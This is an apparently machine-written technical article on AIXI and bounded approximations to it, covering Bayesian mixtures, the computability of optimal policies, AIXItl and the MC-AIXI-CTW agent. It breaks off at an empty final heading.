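# Self-improving approximations of AIXI: whether a bounded agent can approach the optimal universal agent, and what its reward function must be like

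## AIXI and what it means to approach it

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that treats every computable environment as possible and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 and developed it at length in his 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The model combines two older theories. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, predicts how a sequence of data generated by a computable process will continue, and sequential decision theory prescribes how to act given the probabilities. In his doctoral thesis *Machine Super Intelligence*, which Hutter supervised, Legg (2008) presents AIXI as a theoretical model of a superintelligent agent but concedes that it assumes infinite computing resources.

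No computer can run AIXI. People can build programs that get closer to it with more computing time, more experience or better code, but it is far from obvious how close they can get. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Hutter and Legg, compares the theory to thermodynamics, which does not include plans for a combustion engine. A second difficulty is that AIXI pursues whatever increases its reward, so a program that approached it would inherit every flaw in its reward signal.

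### Actions, percepts and histories

At each time step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor movements and data packets, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether it has reached a goal. The history h is the record of all actions and percepts so far.

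A policy π gives the probability π(a | h) of each action a after each history h. An environment ν gives the probability ν(e | h, a) of each percept e after each history h and action a. We write μ for the true environment, the one the agent is actually in. Together, a policy and an environment determine the probability of every possible history, which is the product of the conditional probabilities of its actions and percepts.

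These definitions assume very little. Most work in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, assumes that the latest observation holds everything relevant to the next decision, or that the agent can recover from any mistake. Leike drops both assumptions. A player who loses an Atari game can start the same game again, but a robot that drives off a cliff may learn nothing further. Because the latest observation may leave out something relevant, the agent has no shorter summary of its situation than its entire history.

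AIXI still makes the strong assumption that the agent is outside its environment and affects it only through its actions, as a chess program affects the game only through its moves. But a real program runs on hardware inside the world it acts on.

### Discounting and value

An endless stream of rewards can add up to infinity, so the theory gives later rewards less weight. The usual scheme is geometric. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return from step t onwards is

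(1 − γ) · (rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …)

where the factor 1 − γ keeps the total between 0 and 1. The effective horizon is the number of steps after which all remaining rewards together count for less than some chosen small amount. If that amount is one hundredth, the horizon is 44 steps for γ = 0.9 and 459 steps for γ = 0.99. Other schemes behave differently. If the reward at step t has weight 1/t², an agent that has lived t steps places about half of its remaining weight on the next t steps, so it grows more far-sighted with age.

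The value V(π, ν; h) is the expected return of policy π in environment ν after history h. The Q-value Q(π, ν; h, a) is the expected return of taking action a now and following π afterwards. Each determines the other:

V(π, ν; h) = the average of Q(π, ν; h, a) over the actions a that π may take

Q(π, ν; h, a) = the average of (1 − γ)r + γV(π, ν; hae) over the percepts e that may follow, r being the reward in e

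The optimal value, Vmax(ν; h), is the highest value any policy can achieve. Because rewards are bounded and there are finitely many actions and percepts, some policy always achieves it. Finding that policy requires searching a tree of possible futures, taking the maximum where the agent acts and the average where the environment responds. The tree grows so fast that with two actions, two percepts and a horizon of 44 steps, it has 4⁴⁴ paths, about 3 × 10²⁶.

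AIμ is the agent that knows the environment μ and acts optimally in it. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) regards this case as unremarkable because only computation remains once the environment is known. Hutter observes that unlimited computing power would make chess trivial but would not by itself produce a machine that can drive a car. The theory still needs an account of how to act when μ is unknown.

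### The mixture environment and the AIXI policy

Hutter's solution is to put a stand-in where μ was. The agent starts with a class of candidate environments and a weight w(ν) for each, which expresses its degree of belief that ν is the true one. The weighted average of the candidates is the mixture environment ξ (the Greek letter xi, hence the name AIXI):

ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a), summed over all candidates ν

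When a percept e arrives, the agent revises the weights by Bayes' rule:

new w(ν) = old w(ν) · ν(e | h, a) / ξ(e | h, a)

A candidate gains weight if it gave e a higher probability than the average did, and loses weight if it gave e a lower one. In *AIXIJS*, a thesis that accompanies a browser demonstration of such agents, Aslanides (2016) points out that this generalizes falsification. A candidate that gave e probability zero drops to weight zero, and no later evidence can bring it back. For the same reason, every candidate has to start with positive weight, or the agent could never come to believe in it.

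The mixture ξ takes a history and an action and gives percept probabilities, so it is itself an environment, and everything in the previous section applies to it. The value of a policy in ξ is the average of its values in the candidate environments, weighted by the agent's current belief in each. A policy with the highest value in ξ is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected return given the agent's beliefs.

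AIXI is the Bayes-optimal policy for the class of all computable environments, under a particular set of starting weights. (Strictly, the class is slightly wider because it includes programs that may stop producing output. These define semimeasures, whose probabilities can sum to less than 1.) Each environment ν has a starting weight proportional to 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's therefore starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. The length depends on the programming language, or more exactly the universal Turing machine, so there is a family of AIXIs.

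Written out as far as some last step m, the rule for choosing an action is

aₜ = arg max over aₜ, Σ over eₜ, …, max over aₘ, Σ over eₘ, of [γₜrₜ + … + γₘrₘ] · Σ 2^(−|p|)

where γₖ is the discount weight of step k. The last sum runs over every program p that outputs exactly the percepts e₁ to eₘ when it receives the actions a₁ to aₘ, and |p| is the program's length in bits. Learning has no separate place in the formula. Programs that contradict the history simply drop out of the last sum.

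### An example small enough to work by hand

As an example, suppose an agent has two candidate environments, each with a starting weight of 1/2. In both, action b always gives a reward of 0.5. Action a gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 in the high-reward environment and with probability 0.2 in the low-reward one, and otherwise gives 0. The agent has two steps left and does not discount, so a policy's value is its expected total reward.

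With only one step left, the agent would be indifferent between a and b, since both have an expected reward of 0.5 (for a, 0.5 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.2). With two steps left, the first reward also carries information.

Suppose the agent tries a first. Half the time the reward is 1, and the agent's belief in the generous environment rises to 0.5 · 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.8. The expected reward of trying a again is then 0.8 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.68, more than the 0.5 from b. The other half of the time the reward is 0, belief in the generous environment falls to 0.2, and the expected reward of a falls to 0.32, so the agent switches to b and gets 0.5. Trying a first is therefore worth 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.68 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 1.09. If the agent starts with b, it learns nothing, and the two steps are worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.00.

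| Policy | Generous environment | Stingy environment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| b twice | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| a twice | 1.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| a first, then a again only if it paid | 1.54 | 0.64 | 1.09 |
| The best choice for someone who knows the environment | 1.60 | 1.00 | 1.30 |

The agent therefore explores without a bonus for curiosity. Genewein and colleagues stress that AIXI explores when it expects exploration to increase its reward, and stops once it is certain enough. It can also stop too early, or never begin. If the reward for b is raised to 0.6, the expected total is 1.14 for taking a first and 1.20 for taking b first (the agent's preference switches to b at 0.56). The agent then takes b twice, even in the generous environment, where a would have earned it 0.8 each time.

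The right-hand column of the table is a miniature version of a proposed measure of machine intelligence. Legg and Hutter score a policy by its expected reward in every computable environment, giving each environment the weight 2^(−K(ν)). In the notation above, the Legg-Hutter intelligence of π is

Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν; empty history), summed over all computable environments ν

which is the value of π in AIXI's own mixture before anything has happened. AIXI gets the highest score by construction. As Legg presents it, the measure turns the theory around: if AIXI is an optimally intelligent machine, its definition should yield a definition of intelligence. The attraction for anyone building approximations is that the measure puts all programs on one continuous scale with AIXI at the top.

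Nobody can compute a program's exact score on this scale, so it is mostly useful in proofs. Genewein and colleagues also mention the criticism that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to work in this one. The table supports this criticism, since moving from "b twice" to the Bayes-optimal policy raises the average from 1.00 to 1.09 but lowers an agent's reward in the stingy environment from 1.00 to 0.64.

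### Three meanings of "self-improving"

A program can improve simply by running the same method for longer. Aslanides tested this on a ten-by-ten grid with a hidden reward dispenser. The agent, AIμ, had a correct model of the grid from the start and chose its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of listing them all. With very few samples, it never found the dispenser. Since the agent had nothing to learn, only a lack of computation can explain the failure. According to Genewein and colleagues, some approximations of AIXI are sure to improve with more computing time, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains. *Open Problems in AIXI Agent Foundations*, an online list of research questions, treats a program of this general type, one that keeps revising its answer, as the standard picture of a real-world AIXI.

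Extra speed helps an agent only if it increases the amount of computation the agent can do per step of its environment. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) distinguishes a speed explosion, a rapid increase in computing resources, from an intelligence explosion, and asks whether the inhabitants of a simulated world would notice if all of it ran faster at once.

"Self-improving" can also mean learning a better policy from experience without changing the code. AIXI does this only in a weak sense, because its policy is a fixed function from histories to actions. Leike notes that arriving at a history does not change what a Bayes-optimal agent had already planned to do there. In the example, "switch to b if a gives no reward" was part of the plan before the first move. A bounded agent has no such complete plan, so its policy can improve. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal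 AI*, describe an agent called AIQI that uses its own record to predict the return that will follow each action, and usually takes the action with the highest predicted return. As the record grows, its predictions become more accurate and its choices improve.

Most people who worry about self-improving AI are thinking of a system that rewrites its own code. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the recursive form, in which an upgraded system is better at finding the next upgrade. AIXI's formalism has no place for this, since the agent acts on the environment and its program is not part of the environment. *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*, an online discussion, considers connecting the agent's output to its source code for AIXItl, a variant of AIXI with limits on running time and program length. The objection there is that the resulting formalism is no longer AIXItl. According to a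 reply on the same page, it would still be AIXItl for at least the first time step, but would do badly after that, because it starts without a good model of self-modification and would probably replace itself with something useless.

A guarantee about one of these processes does not apply to the others. For instance, a proof that an agent learns as its history grows applies to an agent whose code is fixed.

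### What "approaching AIXI" can mean

The most literal reading is that a program should take the same actions as AIXI. This is often more than anyone needs. Where two actions tie, AIXI itself may take either. Where they nearly tie, a tiny error of calculation flips the choice and costs almost nothing: if b paid 0.561 in the example, an agent that wrongly tried a first would lose less than 0.002. It makes more sense to compare values. A policy π is ε-optimal in an environment ν if

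Vmax(ν; h) − V(π, ν; h) < ε for every history h

The words "for every history" matter because, as Leike points out, a policy can be ε-optimal at the start and stop being so later. For example, it may behave terribly after improbable events that hardly affect its expected return from the start.

To say that a program "approaches" optimal behavior, one must also say whether its computation or its history is growing. In the first case, the history is fixed, and the question is whether the program settles on an ε-optimal next move as it gets more time to compute. In the second, the program is fixed, and the question is how it acts as its history lengthens. A program may succeed in one case and fail in the other, because more computation does not supply missing evidence, and a program whose search is too shallow cannot make use of a long history.

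Claims about lengthening histories also depend on which policy produced the history. On-policy results concern histories produced by the agent's own actions. Off-policy results concern histories produced by another policy, as when an agent takes over a machine after a different operator has run it for a thousand steps. Researchers call a policy self-optimizing if, on histories that a given other policy generates, its value converges to the optimal value in every environment of the class. Despite the name, this property does not involve self-modification. Hutter proved that AIXI is self-optimizing for every environment class in which some policy is. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can lack the property even though its on-policy guarantees are strong. AIQI learns how valuable an action is when the previous operator chooses the later actions, which may be a poor guide to the value AIQI could achieve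 by choosing them itself.

An agent can approach the optimal value in the mixture ξ, which AIXI attains, or the optimal value in the true environment μ. An agent that approaches the optimal value in μ over time is asymptotically optimal, a property that comes in several strengths. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the gap Vmax(μ; h) − V(π, μ; h) to go to zero with probability 1. Weak asymptotic optimality requires this only of the gap's average over all steps so far, which permits occasional lapses forever. Asymptotic optimality in mean requires the expected gap to go to zero. Each form also has an ε version, which relaxes the target from zero to at most ε.

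AIXI's beliefs do converge in one respect. Leike proves that the value a Bayesian agent expects from its own policy approaches that policy's true value in μ. The result does not cover actions the policy doesn't take. Suppose again that b gives a reward of 0.6, but there is now no final step and the discount factor is below one half. Even if trying a once revealed the true environment, the agent would expect to lose more reward by trying it than it would gain later, so it takes b. Taking b teaches it nothing, so it faces the same choice at every later step. It will estimate the value of b perfectly and, in the generous environment, forgo 0.2 per step forever. The full AIXI can fail in a similar way, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that this overturned a conjecture that AIXI was strongly asymptotically optimal.

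In the long run, matching AIXI is therefore a weaker achievement than matching the best policy for the true environment. Kim and Lee show that a policy which is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal in every environment of a class is eventually within ε of Bayes-optimal in any mixture of that class. The converse is false, because AIXI is Bayes-optimal in its mixture but not strongly asymptotically ε-optimal in every environment. A bounded agent that explores more persistently could thus end up earning more than AIXI.

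However, the asymptotic definitions can make an agent look better than it is, because they all compare it with the best policy from its present position. As Aslanides points out, an agent that has fallen into an inescapable trap therefore counts as optimal, since no other action would do better.

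## How near to AIXI a computation can come

No program can compute AIXI, but incomputability comes in degrees. A program can approximate some incomputable quantities by producing a series of answers that eventually settles on the right one, while others can't be approximated even in this way. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) examine how incomputable AIXI is. They argue that any ideal of a perfect agent must be approximable, because otherwise it would be useless for guiding practical research.

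### Degrees of incomputability

The standard example of an incomputable question is whether a given program will ever halt. No program answers this correctly in every case. But a program can print "no", run the given program, and change its answer to "yes" if the run ends. It changes its answer at most once, and its last answer is always right. However, someone who reads "no" after a billion steps cannot tell whether that answer is the last.

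A function is limit-computable if some program approaches its value in this way. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes the result as approximation to "arbitrary but unknown precision". If a number is only limit-computable, the program will eventually get its tenth decimal place right, but we can't tell from the output when that has happened, as we can for a computable number such as π.

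The arithmetical hierarchy sorts yes-or-no questions by how many times "there is" and "for all" alternate in front of a condition that a program can check.

| Level | Form of the question | Example | What a program can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ₁ | A direct check | Does this program halt within 1,000 steps? | Answer and stop |
| Σ₁ | There is a k such that… | Does this program ever halt? | Confirm a yes, but not every no |
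| Π₁ | For all k… | Does this program run forever? | Confirm a no, but not every yes |
| Δ₂ | Both "there is a k such that for all m…" and "for all k there is an m such that…" | Any question with a limit-computable answer | Revise its answer until it is right |
| Π₂ | For all k there is an m such that… | Does this program halt on every input? | In general, not even that |

The levels continue upwards without end. They can also be described using a halting oracle, an imaginary device that answers any question about whether an ordinary program halts. A computer with this device could answer every Δ₂ question outright and approach the answer to every Δ₃ question by revision. An ordinary computer, even by revision, gets no further than Δ₂.

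A problem is Π₂-hard if solving it would also answer every Π₂ question. No program can therefore compute a Π₂-hard policy just by repeatedly revising its answer.

### Why no program computes AIXI

Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is incomputable no matter which universal Turing machine defines its starting weights. If a program could compute AIXI's actions, someone could write an environment that runs the program to predict each of AIXI's moves. This environment could give a reward of 0 as long as the agent makes the predicted move, and a reward of 1 forever after the first deviation.

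This environment is computable, so AIXI gives it some positive starting weight w. By assumption, AIXI never deviates and receives 0 at every step. A Bayesian agent learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, so the value AIXI expects from continuing approaches 0. The environment assigned probability 1 to every percept that arrived, so its weight has not fallen below w. Deviating would earn the maximum value in this environment, so its value in the mixture is at least w. Once the expected value of continuing falls below w, AIXI has to deviate, which contradicts the assumption.

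The argument rules out computing AIXI exactly, but a program can still come close by one measure. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that the Legg-Hutter scores of computable policies come arbitrarily near to AIXI's. The program only has to store AIXI's first moves in a table and can do anything afterwards, since discounting makes the later rewards almost worthless. With two possible percepts per step and a discount factor of 0.9, a table covering 44 steps needs about 18 trillion entries and loses less than 0.01 of the score. But no general method exists for filling in the table.

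### How a program can approach AIXI's values

To find AIXI's next action, a program needs the probabilities in the mixture ξ. It can first estimate the probability of the history so far by running all possible environment programs in parallel. Each time an environment program p reproduces the percepts in the history, it adds 2^(−|p|) to a running total, which approaches the true probability from below. A function that a program can approximate in this way is called lower semicomputable.

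Predictions are harder, because the probability of the next percept is a ratio of two such totals. The estimate of this ratio converges, but it can rise and fall before it does. Suppose that the programs found so far contribute 0.010 to the probability of the history and 0.004 to the probability of the history followed by percept e. The estimated chance of e is then 0.40. If a newly found program reproduces the history and then outputs e, it might add 0.002 to both totals and raise the estimate to 0.50. If the next one reproduces the history but then outputs a different percept, it might add 0.004 to the first total only and lower the estimate to 0.375.

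The optimal value in ξ is also a ratio of two totals that only rise as they are computed, and Leike and Hutter conclude that it is limit-computable. Their proof requires that rewards are never negative, because a negative reward far in the future could lower the numerator. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) treats this condition as specific to AIXItl, the time-limited variant of AIXI, but Leike and Hutter's proof also relies on it.

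A program that follows this recipe can never determine whether it has run long enough. Suppose the environment programs that have reproduced the history so far have a combined weight of 2^(−40). A 30-bit program may still be running and need another trillion steps to reproduce the same history. When it finishes, it will outweigh all the others combined by a factor of about a thousand, and the best action may change. A general formula for a safe running time would turn the recipe into an ordinary computation, but Leike and Hutter prove that no such computation exists for some universal Turing machines.

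### Ties between actions

The agent must choose one action, and estimates that converge to the true value of every action don't always determine which. If one action is better than the rest, its estimate eventually becomes the highest and remains so, but if two actions are tied for best, neither estimate may ever stay above the other.

In the earlier example, actions a and b both have an expected reward of 0.5 when one step remains. An agent that can only estimate these values, with estimates that improve over time, might get 0.480, 0.495, 0.498 and so on for a, and 0.490, 0.492, 0.499 and so on for b. The lead passes from b to a and back to b, and it can keep changing forever, so a program that always picks the current leader may never settle on an action, although either would do. A rule such as "prefer a in a tie" does not help by itself, because the program would have to recognize an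 exact tie, and no finite number of estimates can distinguish one from a very small difference. This is why the upper bound for the exactly optimal policy is Δ₃, one level above the bound for the values.

The problem disappears if the agent tolerates a small loss. Leike and Hutter round the values to a grid of width ε/2 and use a fixed order of preference among the actions. A similar idea works in a program that keeps its current choice until another action's estimate leads by more than some margin, say 0.01. Once all the estimates are close enough to their limits, the program can switch at most once more, because after that no other action will lead by enough to replace the current one. The action it settles on is at most 0.01 worse than the best.

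Small losses at successive steps add up, so the margin has to be smaller than the total acceptable loss. With geometric discounting, a margin just under (1 − γ)ε is sufficient, which is just under 0.0005 for γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05. Leike and Hutter also point out that the result still holds if ε shrinks towards zero at any computable rate as the history grows. The agent's value then converges to AIXI's value in the mixture.

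The main positive result is that for every ε greater than zero, some limit-computable policy is ε-optimal in AIXI's mixture. The guarantee applies to the action the program would settle on if it could run indefinitely. A real agent has to act by some deadline, and the theorem puts no bound on how bad its choice may be then.

For some universal Turing machines, nothing better is possible. Leike and Hutter construct one for which an agent with ε = 1/9 would have to solve the halting problem. After certain observations, one action leads in half of the mixture to a reward of 1/2 forever. The other leads to a reward of 1 forever if a particular program halts, and otherwise to an environment that stops. Either way, the better action is worth at least 1/8 more, so an agent that can lose at most 1/9 must determine whether the program halts.

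### Is exact AIXI limit-computable?

The abstract of *On the Computability of AIXI* states that AIXI is not limit-computable, but in the theorems this result depends on how one defines value when an environment can stop producing percepts.

Hutter's 2005 book defines value by calculating it up to a last step m and then letting m grow. This definition counts only futures that continue forever. Leike and Hutter give an example in which one action gives a reward of 1 and then ends the environment, while the other gives a tiny reward and nothing more, but the environment continues. An agent that uses the older definition chooses the tiny reward. Their alternative, the recursive definition, adds up rewards as they arrive and includes those received before the environment ends.

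The recursive definition is also easier to approximate. Since rewards are never negative, looking further ahead can only add to its total. With the older definition, looking further ahead also removes futures that turn out to stop, so the total can fall again, which places that definition one level higher in the hierarchy.

| Agent | Exactly optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| AIμ, in a known computable environment that never stops | Δ₂ | Δ₁ |
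| An agent that knows its environment, which may stop | Δ₃; Π₂-hard in some environments | Δ₂; Σ₁-hard in some environments |
| AIXI, recursive definition | Δ₃; Σ₁-hard for some machines | Δ₂; Σ₁-hard for some machines |
| AIXI, older definition | Δ₄; Π₂-hard for some machines | Δ₃; Π₂-hard for some machines |

Much of the difficulty comes from not knowing the environment, as the first row shows. An agent that knows the environment can compute an ε-optimal action by searching only as far as the effective horizon, although it still cannot always tell whether two actions are exactly tied in value.

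Under the older definition, exact AIXI is not limit-computable for some universal Turing machines, and neither are its ε-optimal versions when ε is small enough. Under the recursive definition, exact AIXI is at most Δ₃, and for some machines it is at least as hard as the halting problem. The halting problem is itself limit-computable, so the published bounds do not rule out a program that always settles on an exactly optimal action.

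The second row shows that an exactly optimal policy can be Π₂-hard, but this doesn't close the gap because the proof depends on the tie-breaking rule. In the environment that Leike and Hutter construct, action β always leads to the maximum reward, and action α does so only if the answer to a Π₂ question is yes. The rule selects α in a tie, so an agent that follows it has to answer the question. An agent that always took β would earn just as much reward with a trivial program. The proof therefore shows that following the rule is hard, but not that good actions are hard to find.

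The exact levels of AIXI and its ε-optimal versions therefore remain open problems. For the ε-optimal versions, the hardness proofs cover only specially built machines. More recent work does not seem to have settled either question. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that certain value functions with non-negative rewards are lower semicomputable, which is stronger than limit-computable, but notes that this does not directly improve the result for ε-optimal policies.

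The ε-optimal result under the recursive definition matters most to someone who wants to build an agent. It is positive, but it does not account for computation time.

### AIXItl

Hutter instead started by fixing the resources. The most obvious way to do this is to keep AIXI's design but admit only environments that a program of at most l bits can compute within t steps. Hutter calculated that this takes about 2^l times as long as a brute-force search by an agent that already knows the environment. Even without that factor, the result is disappointing, because the agent is only guaranteed to outperform brute-force searchers, which play chess very poorly under a reasonable time limit.

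AIXItl therefore chooses among complete agents instead of models of the environment. A candidate is any program that reads the history and outputs an action and a number. The number is the claimed value, in the mixture ξ, of letting the program choose all actions from now on. The program may use any method, such as search, a lookup table or rules of thumb.

Hutter admits a program only if the value it claims never exceeds its true value after any history. Otherwise, a program that always printed an enormous number would have the highest claim and take control. The true value is incomputable, so AIXItl requires a mathematical proof that the program never claims too much. Such proofs are possible because a program can approximate values from below. It can run the approximation for a million steps and output the total so far, which cannot be too high. For this purpose Hutter leaves out the division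 by the probability of the history, which is the same for every candidate and so does not affect their order.

The algorithm has three limits: the program length l, the running time t per step and the proof length n. It works as follows:

1. Go through every string of n bits and read it as a proof in a fixed formal system. Whenever a string proves that some program never overstates its value, keep that program.
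2. Discard all programs longer than l bits.
3. Run each remaining program on the current history for at most t steps. If a program has not finished by then, set its claim to 0 and its action to anything.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest claim.
5. Receive the next percept and go back to step 3.

AIXItl needs non-negative rewards for the third step, since otherwise a claim of 0 might be too high. The candidates must also handle histories they would not have produced themselves, because a different program may have been in control until now. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself, likewise acts only on what it can prove.

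AIXItl searches for proofs once, which takes on the order of n² · 2^n steps. After that, each action takes on the order of t · 2^l steps, since there are about 2^l programs to run. The length of AIXItl's own code grows only as the logarithm of l · t · n.

Even small limits require an impractical amount of computation. With l = 100, there are about 10³⁰ candidates, each at most 100 bits long, which is about as much information as twelve typed characters. If each may run for 1,000 steps, a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second needs about 40 million years to choose one action. The proof search takes far longer, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program.

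### What the optimality theorem covers

Hutter proves that AIXItl is at least as good as every program that respects the limits l and t and whose claims can be proved valid in at most n bits. He takes this to mean that if the problem of AI has any computable solution, AIXItl is roughly one. If some program outperforms humans, AIXItl will too, but it will run slower by a very large constant factor.

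In the theorem, however, "as good as" means that the claim AIXItl acts on is at least as high as the claim of any admissible rival. Suppose one program claims 0.40 and has a true value of 0.42, while another has a true value of 0.90 but can justify a claim of only 0.30. AIXItl follows the first because its claim is higher. Hutter acknowledges that some programs may produce good actions quickly but take unreasonably long to justify them. He doubts that a program could be very capable without some process of justification, but concedes that this process may not translate into a provable estimate of value. Other programs may have valid claims that cannot be proved in n bits.

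The claims also do not have to be consistent over time. A program can validly claim 0.9 now, based on a long plan, and claim 0 at the next step because it has run out of time to justify the rest of the plan. A program that claims 0.1 then takes over and may abandon the plan halfway. The claim of 0.9 was true on the condition that the first program stayed in control, but AIXItl replaced it. Hutter discusses a related difficulty in chess, where it is usually hard to continue another player's strategy mid-game. Switching programs is safer between games, or more generally between episodes that are only loosely connected.

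Hutter expects AIXItl's behavior to converge to AIXI's "in some sense" as the limits l, t and n grow, because there are provably valid programs whose claims come arbitrarily close to the optimal value. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike constructs a counterexample using a universal Turing machine that, before running any candidate, spends some time searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, a standard formal system for reasoning about whole numbers. If it found one, every candidate would output a claim of 2, although no value can exceed 1. Assuming that arithmetic is consistent, this never happens, and the machine behaves like an ordinary one. But a proof that some candidate never overstates its value would also prove that arithmetic is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. No candidate can therefore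 be proved valid, so AIXItl has none to choose from, however large l, t and n are.

The machine is artificial, but it shows that convergence depends on a good match between the formal system and the programming language. Leike considers AIXItl needlessly complicated for this reason. Since a limit-computable policy is ε-optimal, one can run the program that approximates it and stop after a fixed time. This gives a computable agent that needs no proofs and converges as the time limit grows. But it has no counterpart to Hutter's theorem, which at least compares AIXItl with every admissible program at a given limit.

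### The price of brute force

AIXItl does not get faster with experience. Each candidate program can learn by storing intermediate results between steps. But AIXItl has to run every program at every step, even those whose claims have been low for a million steps, because any of them may later turn out to be the best. The total running time therefore grows in proportion to the number of actions taken, and the factor of 2^l never shrinks.

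Hutter uses encryption to illustrate the difference between needing little data and needing little computation. Suppose an agent receives a public key and a message encrypted with RSA, a widely used method. The agent can decrypt the message by finding and using the prime factors of the number in the key. This rule has a short description, so AIXI needs to learn very little, but following it by brute force takes an extremely long time. AIXItl could in theory find the factors during its set-up phase, but no practical set-up phase would be long enough.

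Genewein and colleagues give no formula for how quickly the resources of brute-force approximations have to grow, but the costs above give an idea of the rates involved. In AIXItl, admitting programs that are one bit longer doubles the work per step. In a full search with two actions and two percepts, looking one step further ahead quadruples it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing hardware becomes about 1.5 times as cost-effective each year and that spending on it grows about 2.5-fold, for a combined factor of 3.75. At that rate, a decade of growth would allow AIXItl to consider programs about 19 bits longer, or the searching agent to look nine or ten steps further ahead. (They also count a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, but that comes from improvements to machine-learning methods, and a fixed brute-force procedure would not benefit from it.)

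Changing AIXI's prior can also make the ideal itself easier to compute. Schmidhuber's speed prior gives less weight to environments that take a long time to simulate, so a calculation can safely ignore slow programs after a while. This makes AIXI computable, though Genewein and colleagues still regard the resulting versions as impractical.

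## Approximating AIXI with a restricted set of models

Brute force takes a lot of computation because it considers every program. An agent can run on an ordinary computer if its designers replace the class of all programs with a much smaller class that it can average over quickly. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, built the first practical agent of this kind, MC-AIXI-CTW. It approximates both halves of AIXI's formula, replacing the mixture over all programs with context tree weighting (CTW), a method from data compression, and the exhaustive search through possible futures with a Monte Carlo tree search.

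### Context tree weighting

MC-AIXI-CTW writes its history as a string of bits and predicts each percept one bit at a time. Its models are prediction suffix trees. To use one, the program reads the most recent bits, starting with the latest, and takes one branch for a 0 and the other for a 1 until it reaches a leaf. The leaf holds an estimate of the chance that the next bit is 1. After a zeros and b ones at that leaf, the estimate is

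(b + ½) / (a + b + 1)

so it starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.875 after three ones in a row.

The agent doesn't know which tree fits its environment, so it averages over all trees up to a fixed depth D. Each tree starts with a weight of 2^(−Γ), where Γ is the number of nodes in the tree, not counting leaves at depth D. Small trees tend to start with more weight, as short programs do in AIXI.

For example, suppose an agent has two actions, left and right, and its percept is a single bit, 1 for a reward and 0 for none. Let D be 1, so that a tree can use only the latest bit, which is the action just taken. There are then two trees, one that ignores the action and one that has a separate leaf for each action. So far the agent has gone left three times, with a reward each time, and right three times, with no reward.

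In the two-leaf tree, the leaf for "left" gave the three rewards probabilities of 1/2, 3/4 and 5/6, which multiply to 0.3125. The leaf for "right" gave its three zeros the same probability, so the tree gave all six percepts a probability of 0.3125², or about 0.098. The one-leaf tree predicted the three ones and three zeros from the same leaf and gave them a probability of only 0.0049.

| Tree | Starting weight | Probability of the six percepts | Weight afterwards | Chance of a reward if the agent goes left |
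|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leaf | 1/2 | 0.0049 | 1/21 | 0.500 |
| Two leaves | 1/2 | 0.0977 | 20/21 | 0.875 |
| Mixture | | 0.0513 | | 0.857 |

With two trees, anyone can do this by hand. But there are 26 trees of depth up to 3 and 458,330 of depth up to 5, and Veness and colleagues used depths of up to 96. CTW gets the same average without listing the trees. It stores two numbers at each node of a single full-depth tree. The first, L, is the probability that a leaf at that node would have given to the bits that arrived there. The second, W, combines the case where the tree stops at the node with the case where it branches further:

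W(node) = ½ · L(node) + ½ · W(first child) · W(second child)

At the maximum depth, W equals L. Expanding this formula from the root gives the weighted sum over every tree. In the example, it gives ½ · 0.0049 + ½ · 0.3125 · 0.3125 = 0.0513, as in the table. A new bit changes the numbers only along one path from the root, so at depth 5 the program updates six nodes instead of 458,330 trees. The work per bit grows linearly with the depth, and the sum is still exact.

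Veness and colleagues adapted CTW to agents with two changes. They inserted the agent's actions into the history without training the trees to predict them, and they used a separate tree for each bit of the percept, so that later bits could depend on earlier ones.

### Planning by simulation

The agent chooses actions with a search procedure called ρUCT, which simulates many futures from the present history. Each simulation follows the search tree built so far and draws percepts at random from the agent's model, the context-tree mixture. When it reaches a history not yet in the search tree, it adds one node and plays random actions up to the horizon. It then averages the total reward into the estimate of every node it passed through. When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

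Within the search tree, a simulation picks the action with the highest value of

average return + C · √(ln N / n)

where the return is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier simulations that passed through this history, n is the number that tried this action, and C is a constant. Say that 90 of 100 simulations went left, with an average return of 0.6, and 10 went right, with an average of 0.4. With C = 1, left scores 0.83 and right scores 1.08, so the next simulation goes right. Promising actions get most of the simulations, but no action drops out for good.

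The program also updates the context trees during each simulation, as if the simulated percepts had really arrived, and reverses the updates afterwards. A simulated agent can therefore learn something and act on it, so the search can find that an action is worth taking for the information it provides, as in the earlier two-step example.

### What the convergence results guarantee

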